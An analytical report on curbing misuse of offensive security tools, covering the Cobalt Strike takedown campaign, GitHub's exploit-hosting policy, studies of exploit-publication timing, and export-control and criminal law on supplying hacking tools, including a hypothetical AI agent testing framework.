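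These numbers are invented, but the campaign did aim to remove servers faster. Fortra hasn't published how long the average server lasted before the campaign, so outsiders can't check how much of the 80% is due to faster removal. Attackers may also have learned to hide some servers from Fortra and its partners.

If faster removal is the main explanation, the campaign made pirated copies harder to use but did little to reduce the number of people trying to use them. That would still help, because the intruders in Ireland needed weeks inside the network, and a gang that loses its server after a few days has to set up another and may lose contact with the machines it has infected. We don't know how often this saved a victim. Microsoft reported that the number of infected IP addresses had "plummeted" after the order took effect in April 2023, which would be better evidence of reduced harm than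 a server count, but it didn't say by how much.

### Displacement to Sliver and other frameworks

The large fall in Spamhaus' count came later. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026) recorded a 16% decrease in the second half of 2025, and Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) recorded a further 68% decrease in the first half of 2026, the steepest since Spamhaus began tracking the tool. The total of 1,110 is 80% below the peak in late 2023, but the count reached that level more than a year after Fortra announced an 80% fall.

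Spamhaus leaves open whether takedowns caused this, attackers changed tools, or both. Bishop Fox's Sliver grew by 58% in the same six months and took first place, while Cobalt Strike dropped to fourth. Fortra's Erdman said the partners also see more use of similar technologies, including open-source frameworks, as they act against Cobalt Strike.

From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Cobalt Strike lost 2,997 servers and Sliver gained 1,831, so displacement to Sliver could explain roughly 61% of the loss at most. The true share is probably lower, because Sliver was growing anyway and had already more than doubled in the first half of 2025, when Cobalt Strike was growing as well. Havoc lost about 100 servers over the year, so it did not pick up the rest, and DeimosC2, another open-source framework, had only 102 servers in the first half of 2026.

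Cobalt Strike, Sliver and Havoc together had 22% fewer servers in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That may be a real reduction, but Spamhaus' total for all malicious control servers also fell by 13%, so something other than the campaign probably contributed. Servers in China dropped by 58% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which might reflect changes at Chinese hosting companies. Some attackers may also have moved to remote access tools such as AsyncRAT and Remcos, which each had somewhat more servers than a year earlier.

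Other trackers give a different picture of where attackers went, and when.

| Framework | Spamhaus | Recorded Future | Bridewell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliver | Fewer servers in 2024 than in 2023, then rapid growth to first place in 2026 | Lost fifth place among attack tools in 2025 | Notable increase in 2024 |
| Mythic | Not among the top 20 malware families | Kept its position in 2025 | No figure |
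| Brute Ratel | 67 servers in late 2024, outside the top 20 before and since | Among the top 20 attack tools in 2025 | Notable increase in 2024 |

Spamhaus and Recorded Future disagree substantially about Sliver. In 2025 Spamhaus found more servers for Sliver than for any other attack framework except Cobalt Strike, while Recorded Future saw RedGuard, a less familiar tool, overtake Sliver. The companies scan for different things, and each recognises some tools better than others. A shift towards Sliver by 2026 seems likely, since Fortra reports similar movement, but estimates of its size rest mainly on one organisation's data. There is no good evidence of a move to Mythic, which is also open source, although Recorded Future found that Mythic was one of the three tools behind most of the incidents it saw in the United States.

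Attackers still use Cobalt Strike. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) names it and Sliver as the frameworks that continued to dominate attackers' infrastructure throughout 2025. Recorded Future (2026) ranked it among the ten leading malware families in the first half of 2026, using a measure that draws on both servers and samples people submit for analysis.

### Brute Ratel, a smaller leak

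Brute Ratel C4 came out in 2020 as a commercial competitor to Cobalt Strike, and its vendor also vets buyers. In 2022 somebody leaked a cracked version of its server program on underground forums, so vetting kept the tool from general criminal use for at most about two years.

Far fewer attackers used Brute Ratel than Cobalt Strike. It first entered Spamhaus' top 20 in the second half of 2024, with 67 servers against Cobalt Strike's 3,737. Much of even that number came from campaigns by a single customer of Latrodectus, a program that criminals use to install other malware. In May 2025 police took down much of Latrodectus' infrastructure, and both programs dropped off the list. Latrodectus returned in the second half of the year with 370 servers. Brute Ratel did not, though it may only have been below the cut-off, which had risen to 135.

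Both vendors vetted their buyers and both lost control of copies, so vetting alone can't explain why Cobalt Strike had more than fifty times as many servers as Brute Ratel. Cobalt Strike was older and attackers already knew it. A criminal with a working pirated copy of it had little reason to learn Brute Ratel. The Brute Ratel leak therefore probably helped attackers less than it would have if Cobalt Strike hadn't existed.

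Leaks like these are common among the restricted tools that attackers use. Recorded Future names three fully closed commercial products among the twenty most common attack tools of 2025. Brute Ratel and Venom Software had both leaked, and the third has a free version. The list can't show how often vetting fails, because a tool that its vendor kept from criminals would have few malicious servers and wouldn't appear on it.

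### What the takedowns depended on

The Cobalt Strike campaign depended on an owner with a legal claim. Fortra sold licences, so it could argue in court that the criminals' unlicensed copies were unauthorised. Sliver's licence lets anyone download and run the program, so a criminal's copy is as authorised as a tester's, and Fortra's copyright argument doesn't apply. Police can still seize a Sliver server used in a crime, but only through the slower criminal process that the companies had wanted to avoid. If attackers keep moving to open-source frameworks, the civil method will reach fewer of them each year.

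The partners also had to recognise the servers and know which ones to leave alone. Operators can change how Cobalt Strike's traffic looks, but Recorded Future found that about half of the servers with customised traffic in 2025 used the same pattern, which makes those servers easier to find.

Separating criminals from testers was harder, but the vetting helped. Although it had failed to keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, it left Fortra with a list of legitimate customers, so the partners could send thousands of notices without shutting down those customers' tests. Nobody has such a list for Sliver, so a hosting company that receives a complaint about a Sliver server may have to work out for itself whether a red team is renting it.

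Finally, hosting companies had to cooperate. The court order came from the United States and the notices rely on US copyright law, but Erdman says most countries respect that law or have a similar one. The remaining pirated servers are mostly in a small number of countries, or with hosts that respond slowly or have enough government protection to ignore complaints. Erdman considers this an advantage because defenders now know where to look. It helps a hospital that can block traffic to those hosts without losing anything, but is less useful to a company that does business there.

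The campaign also has to continue, because criminals still have the old copies and can rent a new server whenever they lose one. Erdman told TechTarget that Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC expect to keep working on it for "many more years".

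## GitHub's 2021 removal of exploit code and the studies of timing

Fortra and its partners needed a court order and thousands of notices to get pirated copies off other companies' servers, but a site that hosts code can delete it under its own terms of service. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, did this to a piece of exploit code in March 2021. After the dispute that followed, it rewrote its rules on hosting attack code.

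### The Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The company released emergency patches, but other groups soon began exploiting the flaws too. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that attackers infected as many as 100,000 servers within weeks. A week after the patches came out, an estimated 125,000 servers still lacked them.

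On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub took it down within hours. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* quotes GitHub's explanation that the code was for a recently disclosed flaw "that is being actively exploited". The version Jang posted did not run as it was, but three researchers found that it worked after some adjustments. Jang wanted to warn people to patch, and told Vice that it was "ok" for GitHub to remove the code.

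Other researchers were angrier. Dave Kennedy, whose security firm TrustedSec was fielding calls from victims, objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's exploit code for its own product after a patch was already out. Some accused GitHub of a double standard because it hosted similar code for attacking other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, replied that he had seen GitHub remove malicious code aimed at other companies' products too, and he doubted that Microsoft was involved. Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody produced evidence that it had ordered the removal, but that suspicion is hard to dispel when the same company owns both the software and the site hosting the exploit.

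People also disagreed about whether anyone should have published the code. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, regretted that researchers can't share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the risks. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that exploit code can push organisations to install a patch, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Other analysts answered that some small organisations lack the resources to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of Red Canary wanted researchers to study such exploits privately and publish defensive advice instead. Hutchins told Kennedy that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched, and called it reckless to release a complete, ready-to-use attack.

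The removal probably had little effect on attackers or defenders. Copies stayed on archive sites, and Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) describes some researchers trying to publish exploits for the same flaws while others tried to stop them. Tenable complains in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code, but adds that it would be foolish to think nobody could still get it. That weakens the complaint, since defenders could use the archived copies as easily as criminals could.

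### The rule GitHub adopted

GitHub published a draft policy in April 2021 and gave users until 1 June to comment. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, its chief security officer, Mike Hanley (2021), distinguished actively harmful content, which the site bans, from code that researchers merely store there. But The Record pointed out in *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* that the draft would also have let GitHub restrict or remove legitimate research code that attackers were abusing. After complaints, Hanley conceded that the draft's wording on "harm" was too broad, SC Media reported.

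Hanley announced the final version in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The policy explicitly permits dual-use code, meaning code that serves both defenders and attackers. Metasploit and Mimikatz are the usual examples. GitHub assumes that people who post such projects mean well. According to The Cyber Post, it wrote during the consultation that it did not "intend or want to adjudicate intent".

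GitHub's policy as of 2026 keeps this approach. It bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs or managing command-and-control servers. Technical harm covers downtime, data loss, physical damage and overloaded systems. GitHub normally does not remove dual-use code, but it may do so in "rare cases of very widespread abuse" in which attackers are using GitHub itself to distribute the code during an ongoing attack.

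Even then, GitHub usually requires people to log in to see the code. It disables or removes the code only as a last resort, for example when the author has posted it as a gist, a short standalone file that can't go behind a login. GitHub tries to contact the author and keeps restrictions temporary where it can. It does not try to purge every copy from the site. Authors who think a restriction is unfair can appeal for reinstatement. GitHub also recommends, but does not require, that authors label harmful content and give an address for complaints, so that people can settle problems without involving the site. The policy is stricter for npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, which the company considers a place to install and run code rather than to do research.

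This policy probably would not justify the Exchange removal. GitHub said in 2021 that it removed the code because attackers were exploiting the flaw, but the exception now requires that attackers be using GitHub to deliver the exploit. None of the reports describes attackers doing that with Jang's code. If GitHub did act, it would still have to take the code down completely, because Jang had posted it as a gist.

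In 2026 GitHub faced the charge of a conflict of interest again. On 2 April an anonymous researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse published BlueHammer, an exploit for an unpatched Windows flaw, without warning Microsoft. Black & White Path (2026), in *From White‑Hat to Banned Outlaw*, dates Microsoft's patch to 14 April and adds that CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were known to exploit. The researcher kept publishing. Microsoft condemned a later release, YellowKey, for ignoring coordinated disclosure, according to Windows Report's *Researcher Accuses Microsoft of GitHub Ban After Windows Exploit Releases*. (Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor and holds back the details until the vendor has had time to fix it.)

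GitHub banned the researcher's account around 23 May without giving a public reason, and the researcher called the ban vindictive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. The researcher moved the code to GitLab, a rival site. Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026) reports that GitLab suspended the researcher's account there on 26 May. GitLab doesn't belong to Microsoft, so its decision suggests that a host without GitHub's conflict of interest could also object to the releases. Because GitHub didn't explain the ban, it is unclear whether the company applied its exploit policy or another rule. GitHub also removed the agent framework ARTEX the same year.

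GitHub's exploit policy is the same whether or not a patch exists. Most researchers consider patch availability an important difference between the Exchange code, which came out eight days after the patch for its flaw, and BlueHammer, which came out twelve days before its patch.

### When exploit code appears

In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) took 75,807 flaws from the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and looked for matching code in two common exploit collections over six years. They found code for only 3,164 of them, or about 4%. For those flaws, the median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 because some code took months or years to appear.

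Other collections give similar results. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* gives a median of three days and an average of about 21 days for fully functional exploits. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* measured from the patch instead, for the 11,079 public exploits it could match to catalogued flaws. Of these, 14% appeared before the patch and 50% within a month after it.

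An author who delays publishing an exploit may therefore achieve little if other people are working on the same flaw, but the delay could make a real difference for most flaws, because nobody else would publish an exploit for them. Householder and colleagues found that the type of flaw strongly affects the chance that someone will publish an exploit, so an author might use it to guess roughly whether anyone else will.

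### Exploitation before and after the patch

The Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, tried to measure who benefits from early publication. Kenna Security, which sold software for managing flaws, commissioned the work and supplied much of the data. Kenna's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) covers the 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers were known to have exploited by mid-2020. Cyentia combined six sources of data on attacks with records of how quickly hundreds of organisations fixed their machines.

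A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. Organisations took about a month after a patch's release to fix half of their vulnerable machines, and about five months to fix 80%. An exploit published on the day of the patch can therefore still work against most machines, while publishing it later leaves fewer targets. Kennedy and Hutchins were both right about the Exchange servers in March 2021, because the patch existed and tens of thousands of owners hadn't installed it.

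If exploit code comes out before the patch, owners may be able to limit their exposure but have no proper fix to install. In the 2020 data, attacks on such flaws came 47 days earlier on average than attacks on flaws whose exploit code followed the patch. Cyentia also compared how far attacks and repairs had progressed over about 15 months. Attackers were ahead for 9 of those months overall, but for 12 when the code had preceded the patch.

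Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) repeated the comparison with almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and scan data from nearly 500 organisations. The gap grew from 47 days to 98, but Cyentia warned against reading much into the change, since the gap widens as the observation period lengthens. Cyentia then tested three explanations for the gap.

| Explanation | What Cyentia compared | Result |
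|---|---|---|
| Early code makes organisations fix flaws sooner | Time to fix in the first year, with code before or after the patch | 63 days on average with early code, 53 with later code |
| Early code lets security products detect attacks that were already happening | Dates of detection signatures and of recorded attacks | Signatures came more slowly with early code, and less than 0.2% of recorded attack activity fell on a signature's first day |
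| Early code helps attackers | Attacks on exploited flaws with and without public code | Nearly 15 times as much activity with public code, across six times as many organisations |

Cyentia rejected the first two explanations and concluded that publishing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders. It drew the same conclusion, more tentatively, about publishing exploits at any time. It also urged researchers to wait longer after a patch before publishing an exploit. Ormandy's own team, Project Zero, had started to do this soon after the Exchange dispute, waiting an additional 30 days before it published full details.

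The first result is weak evidence against Moussouris's argument that published code pushes organisations to patch. Fixes were ten days slower when the code came early, though one might expect the push to make them faster. This isn't a direct test of the argument, because Cyentia compared early code with later code, and both might push organisations equally. Jang published after the patch, when owners could respond to a warning immediately.

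### Severe flaws attract both researchers and attackers

These studies observed events without controlling who published which exploits. An easily exploited flaw in widely used software attracts both criminals and researchers who want their work noticed. Publication of exploit code would then be correlated with attacks even if the code had no effect on them.

In the 2021 data, 6.5% of flaws had public code, 3.7% had recorded attacks and 1.3% had both. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and under 3% of the others, a ratio of nearly eight to one. An invented example shows how easily selection alone can produce such a ratio. Suppose there are 100 flaws that appeal to attackers and 900 that don't. Attackers exploit half of the appealing flaws and 2% of the rest, whether or not code is public. Researchers publish code for 60 of the appealing flaws and 50 of the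 rest. Attackers will then have exploited 31 of the 110 flaws with public code, or 28%, and 37 of the 890 without it, or 4%, a ratio of almost seven to one.

Adjusting for official severity scores wouldn't solve the problem. Householder and colleagues found that a higher score made publication only slightly more likely, and Cyentia found that attackers mostly ignore the scores. The adjustment would need to account for how useful a flaw is to an attacker, which is harder to measure. When Cyentia compared only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the difference in attack activity grew from 15 times to nearly 30. This makes it less likely that the type of flaw explains the result, but these flaws still vary widely in how many machines they affect and how easy they are to exploit.

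Attacks can also prompt researchers to publish exploit code. Attackers had been exploiting Exchange for about two months before Jang posted anything. In the 2020 data, attacks came before the public code for about a fifth of the flaws.

The comparison of early and late code is also weak because customers install some vendors' fixes much faster than others. Customers took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. A slightly different mix of vendors in the two groups could easily produce a ten-day gap. A vendor that neglects reports might also provoke researchers into publishing early, and its slowness would then explain both the early code and some of the harm.

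The attack data record attempts that security products recognised, including some from authorised tests. An attempt may also target software that the target doesn't have, so fifteen times as many attempts doesn't mean fifteen times as many break-ins. Public code also makes an attack easier to recognise, so the data probably miss a larger share of the attacks that used private exploits. Cyentia checked whether early code led to earlier detection signatures, but that check doesn't remove this bias from its comparison of flaws with and without public code.

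Kenna Security acknowledged in 2020 that future studies would have to account for such confounding factors. A year later it announced that it had ruled out "all other hypotheses" for the gap, but it had tested only two, both about benefits to defenders. The studies are good evidence that attackers use public code heavily, and they weaken the case that early release speeds up repairs. They don't resolve the replaceability problem, because they don't establish how many attacks would have happened without the code.

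### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Attackers now exploit some flaws much sooner, though the figures vary with the measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) gives data from the security company Rapid7 on the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws. In 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 (2026) also found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed, high-severity flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

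VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that flaws took a median of 80 days to reach the company's own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The two lists don't contain the same flaws, so neither median can stand for flaws in general. Both medians also rely on the date somebody recorded an attack, which may be long after the attack began.

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the 884 flaws for which VulnCheck first found evidence of attacks in 2025, attackers had exploited about 29% on or before the day of publication. Mandiant estimates that the average time to exploitation is minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), so on average the first attack came before the patch. Both findings can be true because a few flaws that attackers exploited long before anyone else knew of them can pull an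 average below zero. Mandiant also draws on its own investigations, which may overrepresent serious intrusions.

Rapid7 attributes the acceleration partly to AI, and others have made similar claims about the agent framework HexStrike AI. But attackers aren't exploiting a larger share of flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, equal to 1.4% of those published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. That low count is reassuring about AI-assisted discovery, but it doesn't show whether AI helps attackers exploit the flaws they choose.

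Cyentia's findings that attackers exploit few flaws and that repairs take a long time still hold. Repairs may even be getting slower, as the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

The newer figures don't show whether the 98-day gap still holds, because none of them compares flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out after. When attackers exploit a flaw before it is public, a researcher's later release can't have caused the first attack, but it can still give the method to less skilled criminals while most machines remain unpatched. Waiting for the patch is therefore still sensible, and slower patching is a reason to wait longer after it. The delay will protect fewer people if attackers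 increasingly write their own exploits in the meantime.

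## Export controls and criminal law on supplying hacking tools

GitHub's rules apply only to code on GitHub. Governments also restrict who may supply attack tools. Export controls can require a supplier to get a licence before sending a tool abroad, and criminal law punishes people who supply tools for use in crimes. (The court order against pirated Cobalt Strike servers relied on neither, because the companies sued over intellectual property.)

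### What the 2013 agreement controlled

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among states to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military or security uses). Each member applies the shared lists of controlled items through its own law. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists 42 members, including the United States, the UK and Russia but not China.

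In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries on "intrusion software" to its control list. Intrusion software belongs to one of five categories of spyware and surveillance tools added to the Wassenaar and EU lists since 2012, according to SIPRI (2025). The entries were meant to stop companies from selling such tools to repressive governments. The digital rights group EFF (2015) pointed to wide-ranging evidence that these sales had led to human rights abuses.

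According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, intrusion software is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the way a program normally runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. Spyware and much exploit code fit this definition.

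The members controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled technical information, which export law calls "technology", for making or using those systems and for developing intrusion software. With commercial spyware, for example, the system a police force uses to send out and direct the spyware needs a licence under these entries, but the program hidden on a victim's phone does not, because it is intrusion software. Happe and colleagues describe intrusion software as the controlled item, but official US and EU guidance excludes it.

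The entry on technology caused researchers the most trouble. A researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence, but might need one to explain to a foreign colleague how to write it.

### The American proposal and the 2017 amendments

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on dual-use goods, proposed a rule to apply the new entries. The Bureau received almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections into three kinds. Many commenters thought the entries covered far more than the members had intended and described the technology badly. Many expected licence applications to place a heavy burden on legitimate business, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple security research.

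EFF and the groups that signed its comments wanted action against sales to repressive governments, but warned that the rule's wording would also affect research and testing tools. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*, objected to the definition itself, which describes what software can do and ignores what its author meant it for. This spares officials from judging intent, but Bratus argued that the approach fails for software. Changing how another program runs, for instance, is also a normal part of debugging and of many security products.

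The United States dropped the proposal and went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate. In December 2017 they published three changes:

- The entries now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than the earlier wording about operating it or communicating with it.
- The controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or to cyber incident response.
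- Software that only provides basic updates and upgrades is exempt.

The second change dealt with the researchers' main complaint, but only for information sent to people responsible for fixing a flaw or handling an incident. Sharing for general research doesn't qualify if the recipient has no such responsibility, according to the bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). Researchers who intend to publish their results may be able to use a separate exemption for fundamental research.

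### The American and European rules today

The United States published its revised rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that lets suppliers send controlled tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and it generally excludes government customers in a longer list of countries that concern the United States. It also excludes most private customers in the countries of greatest concern. Suppliers can still send tools there to banks, insurers, medical institutions, subsidiaries of US companies, and private organisations that are fixing a flaw or responding to an incident.

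Suppliers can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. Many commercial penetration-testing products fall under older encryption rules instead, because they encrypt their traffic or crack passwords. In May 2022 the bureau added the same restriction to the exception for encryption products. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes this change as closing a potential loophole.

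The US Bureau of Industry and Security says a tester who runs software on an American server against a foreign client's network isn't exporting the software. A company that hosts a hacking agent for foreign customers might be able to rely on the same reasoning, but in the bureau's example the tester, not the client, operates the software.

EU Regulation 2021/821 includes the Wassenaar entries. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) confirm that a supplier needs authorisation to export a listed tool outside the EU even if the buyer's purpose is legitimate. The Council says the controls are not meant to affect researchers who share information to fix products. However, Happe and colleagues report criticism that the Wassenaar and EU rules hinder such sharing and international bug bounty programmes.

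Article 5 of the regulation adds a control on surveillance tools that are not on the list. An exporter must notify the authorities if it is aware that a customer intends to use such a tool for internal repression or serious human rights violations. "Aware" means positive knowledge, so a possibility of misuse is not enough, but the exporter must still investigate the risks. This control applies only to products whose main purpose is the covert surveillance of people, so it probably doesn't cover a framework for testing company networks. SIPRI reports that authorities have made only limited use of the control.

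### Why publishing a tool removes the controls

Publicly available software is not subject to the US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a program that delivers exploits to a phone so that its owner can remove the manufacturer's restrictions. A company selling such a program abroad may need a licence, but nobody needs one if it is publicly available. The general notes to the EU's control list also exempt software in the public domain. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to those notes.

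Export controls therefore regulate paid vendors more tightly than open publishers. Fortra has to consider them when it sells Cobalt Strike to a foreign customer, while Bishop Fox can post Sliver for anyone in the world to download. A criminal in an embargoed country who can't legally buy Cobalt Strike can get Sliver in minutes, so controlling sales achieves little where a public tool does the same job.

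The exemption also puts limited sharing at a disadvantage. Suppose a developer wants to give an unpublished framework to ten trusted testers in other countries. If the framework is a controlled item, each transfer is an export, and the developer has to check where each tester lives and whether any of them works for a government. Posting the code publicly requires none of these checks. In the 2019 dispute over attack tools, the critics of open release wanted professionals to share tools privately, which export law makes harder than publishing them. The difference may be small in practice, since ACE would allow most such sharing without a licence.

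There are reasons to treat publication differently from sale. The members were mainly concerned with companies that sell surveillance systems to governments, and such companies have little reason to give their products away. When a tool is sold, officials can assess the named buyer, which they can't do with a public download. Checking buyers also produces customer records like those that helped Fortra's takedown campaign.

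It is hard to say how much the controls have reduced misuse. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its rule, it had no export records for this type of tool, so it estimated the number of licences from figures for all computer and telecommunications services. It expected the effect on business to be minimal.

Even a framework that its author keeps private or sells may fall outside the controls, which cover software "specially designed" to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. A framework built to write and launch exploits might meet that definition, but a general model connected to ordinary tools through MCP probably would not, even if it could do much the same damage.

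### Three offences of supplying tools

Publication gives no such protection under criminal law. The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, requires its members to criminalize certain kinds of computer misuse. Article 6 covers making, selling and distributing tools for such misuse, including placing them online for others to use.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says the drafters argued at length over testing tools. If the article covered only programs designed exclusively for crime, prosecutors could rarely prove a case, but if it covered every program, guilt would depend entirely on the supplier's intent. The drafters compromised on programs "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for committing an offence, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. The supplier must also directly intend somebody to use the program for a crime. A separate paragraph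 exempts tools for authorised testing.

British law is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, added by amendments passed in 2006, covers any "article", whether or not its main purpose is criminal. Under the current wording, given in *Computer misuse offences*, it is an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used for computer misuse, or to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. A person can therefore commit the second offence without wanting anyone to misuse the tool.

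Security companies worried from the start that the UK's ban on hacking tools would cover ordinary research tools. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the government issued its first guidelines after lobbying by people with this concern. The current guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors that the supplier must have believed misuse was likely, and that suspicion is not enough. The Act doesn't define "likely". Prosecutors should look at what the tool does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, such as whether they sent it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. They should also consider whether the tool was developed solely for crime, is widely sold through legitimate channels, and has many legitimate users.

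These questions should protect an established product like Metasploit, but they are less reassuring to anyone releasing a new tool, which has no users yet. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argues that only a change in the law would give researchers the reassurance they need.

Two cases that the Crown Prosecution Service cites involve much clearer wrongdoing than publishing a testing tool. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty to a section 3A offence and other offences, but he had attacked the websites of two universities and a police force himself. A teenager named Mudd sold a program for overloading websites, which he and his customers used in 1.7 million attacks. He admitted offences under sections 1 and 3, which cover unauthorised access and impairing computers, so his conviction didn't depend on section 3A even though he was obviously a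 criminal supplier.

Germany's section 202c, in force since August 2007, covers programs "whose purpose" is to commit certain computer crimes. A manager at a penetration-testing company, a computer science professor and a Linux user feared they could be prosecuted for the tools they used and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court declined to hear their complaints in 2009 because the law, properly interpreted, didn't apply to what they had described (*BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07*).

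The court held that the law covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it intending to use it for these crimes, and only if there is outward evidence of that intention, such as the program's design or advertising that clearly targets illegal users. It isn't enough for a program to be suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, so the law doesn't cover dual-use tools. Testers may even obtain malware for authorised tests.

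The risk begins when somebody passes malware on. The court accepted that a supplier can be guilty without wanting a crime to happen, if the supplier expects that one may happen and accepts that possibility. It agreed with the Justice Ministry that posting malware freely on the internet suggests the supplier accepts it, because the supplier can no longer know who will get the malware.

| Law | Tools covered | Supplier's state of mind |
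|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Direct intent that somebody use the program for crime |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article | Intent that somebody use it for crime, or, when supplying it, belief that this is likely |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Programs whose developer visibly intended them for computer crime | Expecting that somebody may use the program for crime, and accepting it |

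### An agent framework with an authorised-use notice

Suppose an author posts a free agent framework that plans penetration tests and runs the tools for them. A notice on the page limits its use to systems the user has permission to test. The author has no contact with the people who download it, and some of them turn out to be criminals.

Export controls would probably not apply, because the code is public. The notice doesn't change that as long as anyone can still download the code and pass it on.

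Under Article 6 and section 202c, the first issue is what the author designed the framework to do. The notice is some evidence of a legitimate purpose. It would be stronger evidence if the documentation and features matched it, and much weaker if the framework also generated ransom notes or the author advertised it on a criminal forum. An ordinary testing framework should fall outside both laws even without the notice. If the framework did count as malware in Germany, the notice might not protect the author, because posting the framework openly would still suggest that the author accepted the risk of misuse.

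The professor's case nearly settled how much legal protection a warning gives. He gave students security tools, some of them from a public web page, and told them not to break into other people's computers. He assumed that a few did so anyway, and had heard reports of it. Germany's Constitutional Court did not decide whether he had accepted the misuse in the legal sense, because his tools were dual-use and fell outside the law regardless.

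In Britain, the notice could help or hurt the author's defence. It shows that the author considered who would use the framework, as prosecutors are supposed to ask, but also that the author foresaw misuse. Foreseeing that a stranger might misuse a tool is probably closer to suspicion than to belief, but that argument gets weaker if the author learns of real attacks and keeps supplying the framework unchanged. Denying responsibility, as ARTEX's author did in 2026, wouldn't change what the author believed.

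Publishing a hacking tool openly avoids export controls but counts against the author in a British criminal case, because prosecutors prefer distribution to a closed, vetted list. A vendor that checks its buyers is safer from a section 3A charge but has more to do under export controls.

Under the German ruling, someone who modifies a fork of the framework for criminal use could be guilty even if the original author is not. Connecting the original framework to a more capable model doesn't change what its author intended. If a framework consists largely of written instructions for a model, a German court might first have to decide whether those instructions are a computer program. British law may be easier to apply to such a framework because it uses the broad term "article".

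A notice might be more useful as a binding term of the licence. If the licence permits only authorised testing, the tool's author might be able to argue in court, as Fortra did, that an attacker's copy is unlicensed. The author would need money for lawyers, though, and someone would have to be able to find the attacker's servers.

All of these laws predate agent frameworks, as do the two export regimes that Happe and colleagues cited in July 2026 as examples of attempts to regulate offensive tools. CISA's 2026 guidance specifically addresses agent frameworks, but it is about defending against their misuse. The German ruling concerned conventional testing tools and malware, and the two British defendants had carried out attacks themselves, so none of these cases settles how a court would treat someone who wrote an agent framework.

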